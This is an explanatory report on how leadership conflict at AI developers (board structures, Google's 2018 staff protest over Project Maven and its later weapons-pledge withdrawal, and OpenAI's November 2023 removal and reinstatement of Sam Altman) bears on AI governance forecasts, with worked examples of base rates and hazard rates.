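# Leadership conflict at AI developers and its place in AI governance forecasts

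## How AI developers are governed and how their future is forecast

An AI developer is a company that trains its own advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. A small number of people lead these companies, and since 2018 several of them have fought with their boards, left over disagreements or faced organised pressure from their own employees. These conflicts matter outside the companies because much of AI governance, meaning the laws, corporate rules and promises that steer how companies build and release AI, still depends on what the developers' leaders choose to do. AI forecasters also have to make assumptions about who will run the leading developers, what safety rules those companies will follow and how many rivals they will have. The blind-spot claim is that forecasters tend to overlook leadership conflict when they make these assumptions.

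### Who can remove a leader

Like many large American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders normally elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* chapter, a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can act for the whole board, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove any director, with or without cause. Shareholders cannot, however, dismiss the chief executive directly. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which shareholders tried to do so, and the court held that only the board had that power.

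Amazon, which trains its own models, is governed like an ordinary listed company. Its *2026 Proxy Statement* describes a single class of shares with one vote each and a yearly election for every director. The chief executive needs the confidence of the board, which in turn needs the confidence of shareholders.

In founder-controlled companies, shareholders still elect the directors and the directors can still dismiss the chief executive, but one person holds most of the votes. These companies usually do this by issuing a second class of shares with 10 or even 20 votes each (Fortune, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes at Meta and about 14% of the economic interest, according to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*. Under the usual rule, Meta's directors could still dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then vote in new directors.

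The directors of SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's xAI in early 2026, cannot remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Only holders of the super-voting shares can, and Musk controls those shares. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor quoted in the Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, called the clause uncommon because controlling owners normally rely on their power to replace the board. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, found the clause in the public filing and reported that Musk holds 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 85.1%. Either figure gives Musk a majority, so the board has almost no way to oust him.

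A company's status as a public benefit corporation determines what its directors must consider, but not who can remove them. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The legal test is also lenient to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. Directors do get some protection in a takeover. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that it could not review a public benefit corporation's sale under the *Revlon* standard, which focuses on getting shareholders the best price, as the law firm Cooley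 reported in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with an unusual way of electing directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and whose special share lets it elect and remove directors. The trust elects four of the seven directors and the shareholders elect the other three, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), written just after the company's stock market listing in November. The seven co-founders together hold a single share that carries 50.1% of that shareholder vote.

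Under the default Delaware rule, four of seven directors can dismiss a chief executive. The trust may have difficulty getting four votes, because one of its seats requires an additional approval and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted one of its four seats as vacant in October 2026. The chief executive could break ties at the time, so the trust's three directors could not have outvoted the other three, at least if the tie-break applies to a vote on the chief executive's own job. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concluded from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

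If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the founders' share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders, and the share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding entity for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A deep enough rift would therefore give ordinary investors control of three board seats. Once the share is gone, the board moves to staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors on staggered boards only for cause, so those directors would be harder to remove than today's.

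OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit controls it. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit has no shareholders who could vote out its own directors. State attorneys general supervise charities, but they act on breaches of duty and do not choose chief executives. A majority of a small nonprofit board can therefore remove the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable companies, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023 when it removed Sam Altman, who returned five days later. It is doubtful that the present board would act as a separate check, because the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors, including Altman. Transformer pointed out this overlap in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

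### Power outside the boardroom

Altman came back because most of OpenAI's employees, who had no votes, threatened to leave. Few people know how to train a leading model, and rivals are eager to hire them. Top researchers were already in demand in 2015, when Greg Brockman recruited OpenAI's first employees from a list of them. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join OpenAI. A researcher who leaves takes know-how that is hard to replace, and losing a whole team at once could set a company back by months. A board therefore has to consider the risk of departures before dismissing a popular leader, even if its charter allows the dismissal.

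Investors' influence over AI developers comes from their ability to offer, delay or refuse the next round of funding. According to the listing prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has general voting rights. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, but it appoints none of OpenAI's directors.

Suppliers of chips and cloud computing are often investors too, and their contracts give them rights beyond those that come with their shares. Anthropic's contracts with such suppliers set when it can draw financing, which delivery milestones unlock payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner put Anthropic's contractual commitments at $70.7 billion for the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Zinner also cautioned that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.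 Some suppliers are also tied to competitors. Axios reported that Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

### Leadership conflicts and safety commitments

"Leadership conflict" covers board fights, founders' departures over disagreements, and staff revolts. In a board fight, directors struggle with each other or with the chief executive over who runs the company and on what terms. A founder's departure counts only if a disagreement caused it, which rules out retirement, illness and a friendly move to another job. The cause can be hard to establish, since founders often give polite reasons at the time and franker ones years later. In a staff revolt, employees collectively put pressure on their own company through letters, threats to quit or public resignations. One episode can fit more than one description but should be counted only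 once. OpenAI's 2023 crisis, for example, began as a board fight and became a staff revolt within days.

Some of these conflicts concern safety commitments, which are a developer's stated promises to limit its work or set conditions on it for the sake of safety. OpenAI made a binding commitment during its 2025 restructuring, on terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Transformer reported that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company's directors also may not weigh shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. The committee still has to be willing to use its power, and the foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no vote on the company's board. Outsiders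 have had little to judge the arrangement by so far. In September 2026, the critics at Not For Private Gain (2026) were still waiting for OpenAI's first report under the agreements.

In 2023, OpenAI promised to reserve a fifth of the computing power it had then secured for research on controlling very capable AI. No regulator had required the promise and no outsider could enforce it, so whether OpenAI kept it depended on the leaders who had made it. Voluntary commitments can also depend on what rivals do. Mowshowitz inferred from Anthropic's listing documents that the company will host outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does the same.

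### How people forecast AI

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays $1 if a chief executive leaves by December trades at 7 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 7%. Thin trading, fees and the cost of tying up money can distort the price. Mowshowitz used such prices to estimate that disappointing revenue news had lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4% before its shares were on sale.

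On question platforms such as Metaculus, people submit probabilities without having to stake money. The platform combines the forecasts and later scores them, commonly by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Trend models extend a measured curve, such as growth in the computing power used for training, and omit leadership conflict unless the modeller adds it. Scenario studies, of which *AI 2027* is the best known, describe one or more possible futures in detail. Their writers mostly want to test plans and expose assumptions, so a scenario can be useful even if it is not the most likely future.

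Three ideas from statistics come up repeatedly in this subject, and household boilers can illustrate them. Suppose someone tracks 20 boilers for five years and records ten breakdowns, with no boiler breaking down twice in the same year. The records cover 100 boiler-years, so the *base rate* of breakdowns is 10% a year. For companies, the unit is the company-year, which is one company observed for one year.

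The *hazard rate* is the rate at which an event occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. Suppose a group of boilers has ten breakdowns in 100 boiler-years, and boilers more than 15 years old account for half of those boiler-years and eight of the breakdowns. An old boiler that is still working then has a 16% chance of failing in the coming year, and a newer one has a 4% chance. If the 16% rate stays constant, the old boiler's chance of failing within three years is 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%. AI developers may differ in the same way, and a rate for board fights that combines OpenAI with SpaceX describes neither company well.

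A *conditional forecast* compares the probability of an outcome if some other event happens with its probability if that event does not happen. Perhaps a family has a 50% chance of spending a night in a hotel this year if its boiler fails, and a 2% chance otherwise. With the 10% base rate, the overall chance is

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 2% = 6.8%.

### Three forms of the blind-spot claim

A forecaster can get the hotel question wrong in three ways. Someone who never thinks of boilers will answer 2%. Someone who considers a breakdown but puts its chance at 1% will answer about 2.5%. Someone who knows the true breakdown rate but doesn't realize that a cold house could lead to a night in a hotel will also answer 2%. These errors are almost the same size, but each needs a different remedy, and evidence that a forecaster made one of them is not evidence that they made the others.

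The claim that forecasters *left out* leadership conflict is the easiest to check. It gains support if no prediction market, platform question or scenario mentioned such a conflict before one broke out. A dated question about whether a particular chief executive would still be in the job counts against it, even if nobody had the eventual conflict in mind. Questions that appeared after the news broke are not evidence either way. Omission from a scenario is weaker evidence than omission from a large question platform, because a scenario writer has to leave out nearly everything.

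Judging whether forecasters underestimated the chance of leadership conflict requires many forecasts, because an event with a 5% probability should still happen one time in twenty. If forecasters gave 5% to each of ten independent events, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 40%, so a single occurrence would not show that they were wrong. The chance of three or more would be only about 1%, so that result would be good evidence that the probabilities were too low. If the events occurred about as often as forecast, the claim that forecasters underestimated conflict would fail. Real data will seldom settle the question this clearly, because there are few AI developers and their troubles are connected.

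The claim that forecasters *ignored the effects* of leadership conflict is the hardest version to establish. Its supporters would need to find forecasts of safety policy, competition or the pace of AI that did not change when a conflict broke out, or conditional forecasts that were the same with and without one. They would also need to show that the conflict changed the outcome. If the same safety team would have closed anyway, or the same rival would have appeared a few months later, the forecasters were right not to change their forecasts.

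## Google's staff protest over military AI, 2018 to 2026

In late February 2018, Google employees learned from an internal mailing list that their company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The contract was part of Project Maven, which the US Defense Department had started in April 2017 because its drones collected far more video than its analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* reported that the Pentagon wanted software that could pick out vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. Google supplied tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software. The company called the use "non-offensive" because the software only flagged images for a person to review.

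Employees and managers disagreed about how closely Maven was linked to killing people. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Maven's algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. But some drone strikes depended on this kind of image analysis to identify people as targets, according to The Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018). Many of Google's leading AI researchers feared that Maven was a first step towards lethal uses of their work.

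### From the letter to the end of the contract

Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to pull out of Maven and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures in April, according to a New York Times report that the think tank CNAS excerpted, and nearly 4,000 by mid-May. About a dozen employees resigned, according to Gizmodo (2018), which interviewed several of them. Besides objecting to the drone work, they thought that executives had become less open about contentious decisions and less interested in hearing objections.

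The protest seemed to achieve little for three months. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract and then hosted debates with speakers on both sides. Google also remained a leading contender for JEDI, a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. On 1 June, however, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018).

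The employees did not get everything they had asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the 18-month contract ran out in March 2019, and it did not rule out other military AI contracts, as The Intercept (2018) reported. After Google left, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

Giving up the contract cost Google little at the time. The Bulletin valued it at $9 million to $15 million, and Google's revenue the year before was $110 billion. The possible future income was much larger. One Google official had expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year, and success there could have helped the company win the JEDI contract.

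### The pledge on weapons

On 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which set out seven objectives and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people." It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. These were safety commitments, although they concerned what customers do with AI and not whether developers can control it.

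The order of events is good evidence that the protest produced the pledge. Google first mentioned that it was drafting "policies and safeguards" when reporters asked about Maven, after the news had caused an uproar inside the company. Managers then promised staff an update within weeks. By mid-May they had not delivered one, and a departing employee complained that Google should have settled the ethical questions before signing the contract. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) also describes the principles as the result of months of internal debate over Maven. Google might have published AI principles anyway, but it seems less likely that a company bidding for Pentagon contracts would have banned weapons work without pressure from its staff.

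The pledge was still much narrower than the policy the employees had demanded. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge might not even have prohibited Maven. Google had always said that Maven's purpose was to save analysts from tedious work, and it could have argued that tagging objects in a video does not "directly" facilitate injury.

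### Withdrawal in February 2025

Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. It gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. They wrote that since 2018 AI had changed from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and called for companies and governments to work together on AI that "supports national security."

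In place of the ban, Google promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. The 2018 principles had applied a similar test to technologies likely to cause overall harm, but they ruled out weapons separately, whatever their benefits. The new wording also commits Google to "appropriate human oversight," as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). The new test is harder for outsiders to check than the weapons ban was, because it depends on Google's own judgement of benefits and risks.

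Google's reasons are only partly convincing. A general-purpose model can have military uses that nobody designed it for, so a rule about a technology's "principal purpose" had become harder to apply. That was a reason to rewrite the rule, but it doesn't explain why Google abandoned it. Competition, which Google cited, is a more direct explanation. Another is politics, since Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Google's post didn't mention the promises it was dropping.

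### Military contracts and renewed protest

Google had taken on contentious government work before it withdrew the pledge. In 2021 it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to public bodies there. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work relevant to weapons or intelligence. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Nimbus gives Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers access to advanced AI tools.

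In April 2026, less than fifteen months after dropping the pledge, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." The contract states that the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. The protesting employees also objected that Google cannot monitor how the Pentagon uses its models on networks cut off from the outside, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

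More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to reject a classified military AI contract. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The number of signatories rose to about 1,000 by early May. Google went ahead with the contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

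A few employees then resigned. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, quit in June over the Pentagon work (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, followed in October. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of his BBC interview, Kirsch said Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them. Liguori spoke publicly despite contractual restrictions, and Breese reported that she helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. By November 2026 this reversal was the clearest concession the new protest had won, and it did not affect the contract.

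### How long the pledge lasted and what changed

The pledge stood for about six years and eight months, from 7 June 2018 to 4 February 2025. Critics who regard Nimbus as a breach would say the pledge held for about three years, but whether Nimbus was a breach depends on disputed facts about how Israel uses Google's services.

If the pledge had faced a constant risk of withdrawal, the best estimate of the hazard rate from this one case would be

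1 ÷ 6.66 years ≈ 0.15 per year,

which is about a 14% chance of withdrawal in any given year. A single case can't establish much, however. The 95% confidence interval covers annual chances from less than 1% to more than 40%. The estimate is also probably too high for staff-won commitments in general, because people notice and study this pledge partly because Google withdrew it. A constant risk is a poor assumption too, since the pressures on Google changed a great deal between 2018 and 2025.

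One change was competition. In 2018 Google could decline military AI work with little fear that a rival would gain a decisive lead by taking it. By January 2024 OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses, and by May 2026 Google was one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's managers could therefore argue that refusing would give the business to competitors without keeping AI out of the military.

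Staff had also lost bargaining power. The 2026 letter drew about a quarter as many signatures as the 2018 one, although Google's workforce had roughly doubled. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and that Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists after the protest. News of Maven had spread on an internal mailing list. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the 2026 deal because Google had never clearly announced it. These explanations are plausible, but some employees may have changed their minds about military work. Ordinary staff probably lost the most bargaining power, because Google still depends heavily on a small number of leading researchers, some of whom have left for rivals.

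Finally, the government wanted AI more than it had in 2018 and was willing to punish a refusal. Maven was a small pilot, and the Pentagon did not retaliate when Google left it. In 2026, when Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful purposes" terms, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. That threat helps explain why Google signed in April 2026, but not why it withdrew the pledge more than a year earlier, making itself available for such work before anyone had publicly forced it to.

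### Whether the pledge made a difference

The best evidence that the pledge shaped Google's conduct is the business the company gave up. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers that Google would forgo certain government contracts. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications, so the pledge may not have been decisive. But the protest damaged Google's reputation at the Pentagon, where some officials were reportedly still reluctant to rely on the company in March 2026 because it had abandoned Maven. The fact that Google deleted the pledge is also some evidence that managers found it inconvenient, since they could have left an empty promise on the website.

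However, Google could always revoke the pledge. In 2018 the company called its principles "concrete standards," but in the same document it promised "a willingness to adapt" its approach over time. No regulator, court or staff body had to approve a change. The pledge also survived mainly during years when Google had little to lose by keeping it, because the company had few military AI products to sell and the Pentagon had not yet made broad access to leading models a priority.

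Both arguments are largely right, because they address different questions. The pledge probably kept Google out of some military work for several years, a substantial result for a protest by people with no formal power. But it gave little protection once military work became valuable and refusal became risky, which was when the employees needed it most. Google also had other restraints. In 2026, with the pledge gone, it stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review.

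In 2018 Google's employees asked for a policy, and the managers who granted it kept the power to change it. Such a commitment depends on the pressure that created it, which is hard to maintain because employees leave, the company hires people who never took part, and managers learn how to make the next protest harder to organise. The employees could have sought something more durable, such as a contractual right to refuse weapons work or a requirement that an outside body approve changes to the policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general at least gives a public official a role in enforcement.

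## OpenAI's removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

Google's employees won a pledge from their managers in 2018 despite having no formal power. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday, however, Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were off the board.

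Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over its turn towards profit. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and the jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Altman testified, as did Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023. The jury also watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Helen Toner, then a director. Their statements under oath deserve more weight than the anonymous quotes in 2023 press coverage, but most of these witnesses had something at stake. Altman was a defendant, and Murati has since co-founded an AI company of her own. Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This gave him a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes his criticism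 of Altman more credible.

### Four votes out of six

At the start of 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had nine members, and three left during the year. Reid Hoffman, an early investor, had co-founded a rival developer, Inflection. Shivon Zilis had to leave because Elon Musk, the father of her children, was starting a competitor. "There is nothing to be done," she wrote to a friend, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left to run for office.

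The departures mattered because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any colleague by written consent, without notice or a meeting. With the board down from nine members to six, a majority required four votes instead of five, and four directors came to want Altman out. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that they were Sutskever; Toner; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman.

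In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for "at least a year." He rejected the word "planning" because the idea had not seemed feasible before. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam." His vote was decisive because the board would have split three to three had he opposed the removal.

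The board seats stayed empty because the directors could not agree on how to fill them. According to Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding an expert in AI safety. The candidates included Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, two well-known researchers on AI risk. Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups, and the deadlock kept them out too. Two new directors loyal to Altman would have saved his job, since the four votes to remove him would not have been a majority of eight.

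### Signs before the vote

Relations at the top of OpenAI had been poor for more than a year. In September 2022 Murati wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently gave it to him directly. She wrote that constant panic "generates chaos and churn." Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling its board. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Zilis told the court that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. She works for one of Musk's companies, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

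In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave the board because of a conflict of interest, since D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that offered several companies' language models. But the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training rival models should disqualify a director, and Quora trained none. Toner came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to oversee the company more actively. The directors also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had not told them. Altman testified that he held it temporarily for tax reasons and never received money from it.

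The last dispute before the vote was about Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Weeks later, he voted with her to remove Altman.

Outsiders knew little of this beyond the facts that a nonprofit board controlled the company, that the board had lost a third of its members without replacing them, and that one director had criticised the company in print. Those facts were reason to think trouble more likely than at an ordinary technology firm, but not to predict a dismissal in November. The attempt to push out D'Angelo, which only a handful of people knew about, was a much better warning because it showed that the chief executive was already trying to change who had a vote.

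### The case against Altman

The directors relied heavily on a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote at the request of the board's independent members, most likely D'Angelo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, as a disappearing email. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He also sent the board a second memo that criticised Brockman.

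A serious weakness of the memo was that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her information with the other people involved. One section accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he knew about this only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to those colleagues himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

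The other directors also had grievances of their own. McCauley confirmed under oath that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's slowness over adding a safety expert to the board;
- his claim that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4;
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without that board's review;
- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release;
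- his false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave;
- his claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review.

"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman testified, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

Three of McCauley's six incidents concerned safety reviews, so the dismissal was not merely a clash of personalities. Press reports that week linked it to a research project called Q*, but Q* is not among the six incidents, and the directors did not act because of a particular dangerous system. Toner described the cause as "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati called her own concerns "completely management related." The common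 complaint was that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, which left them unable to supervise safety or anything else.

### From Thursday to Wednesday

Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that the four directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call at about noon on Friday. Altman testified that they would say only that he had not been consistently candid. When they told him they would announce the decision in a blog post, he warned that this would cause chaos and called it "a terrible way to execute it." They replied that it was too late to stop, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom report, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The public statement repeated the phrase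 about candour and gave no examples.

The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. Three senior researchers then resigned too. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had received almost no warning.

On Saturday Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Press reports citing anonymous sources said the directors had agreed in principle to resign and then missed a deadline. A text message included as an exhibit in the trial gives these reports some support. In it, Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back."

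Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the directors had appointed two days earlier, was trying to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch, after two other candidates had reportedly turned them down. Murati texted Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this."

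Early on Monday, Nadella moved to bring Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees to Microsoft. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023) reported at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time that they would join the company. At 6:49 a.m. it reported a letter in which OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the whole board resigned. The signatories said they might join the new Microsoft group under Altman and Brockman. By one count, 745 of 770 employees (97%) signed, while Field puts the total at more than 750.

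Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever signed it too. He said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). He later testified that he changed his mind because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", and that he had not been worried about losing his shares.

Even after Sutskever reversed his position, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had a majority. They held three of the four board seats left after Altman and Brockman had gone. They could lawfully have kept Shear in charge indefinitely, but they negotiated, and late on Tuesday they accepted Altman's return under a new board. His reinstatement is usually dated to Wednesday 22 November.

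### The talks with Anthropic

Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a proposal that weekend for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the other directors about it on a call, and they then held a second call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found the company. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

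Who approached whom remains unclear. Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner. His next sentence, that "they reached out with a proposal," suggests that Anthropic made the first approach, but he had just testified that he had heard only speculation about any such contact. Press accounts describe Dario Amodei as refusing to negotiate, which implies that the directors approached him. That version, though still an inference, fits better with the directors' other actions that weekend, when they were offering the chief executive's job to several outsiders.

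The accounts also differ on Anthropic's reaction. Sutskever recalled that its leaders expressed excitement and then raised practical obstacles, but he could not say what the obstacles were. Both versions could be true if Anthropic's leaders liked the idea on the call and decided against it afterwards. The talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began, but a board fight had led within about two days to serious discussion of merging two of the leading AI developers. A merger would have changed competition in the industry far more than a new chief executive at one company would have.

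### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor, and several things pushed the employees towards leaving.

One was money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The amounts were very large. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire most of the staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares, or $29 billion with them. Spread evenly over 770 people, the lower figure comes to

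$25 billion ÷ 770 ≈ $32 million each.

The real distribution was surely very uneven, and some of the holders may have been former employees. But many signers of the letter had personal fortunes that depended on OpenAI's value, and investors were telling them that the company needed Altman to stay valuable.

Nadella's offer to hire the whole team at Microsoft then made it much easier for OpenAI's employees to leave. Without it, they would have had to scatter among rivals or start again without computing power, and many would probably have stayed. Microsoft could afford to hire them, and it also had extensive rights to use what OpenAI had already built, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quoted. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft's position as "below them, above them, around them." On the Monday, Fortune (2023) judged that Microsoft was "clearly the power player here."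 Altman testified that the job at Microsoft tempted him, but the offer could put pressure on the directors without anyone moving, as long as they believed that the staff could leave.

The directors said little about why they had removed Altman. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported Nadella's testimony that he never received a specific explanation beyond the published phrase. Other people supplied their own explanations. On Sunday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss," in an email reproduced in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). This was partly true. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October, and part of the memo concerned a rivalry that Sutskever blamed Altman for creating. But an employee who heard only this explanation, and knew nothing of the safety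 reviews or the fight over board seats, would have thought that a disappointed subordinate had talked three outsiders into a coup.

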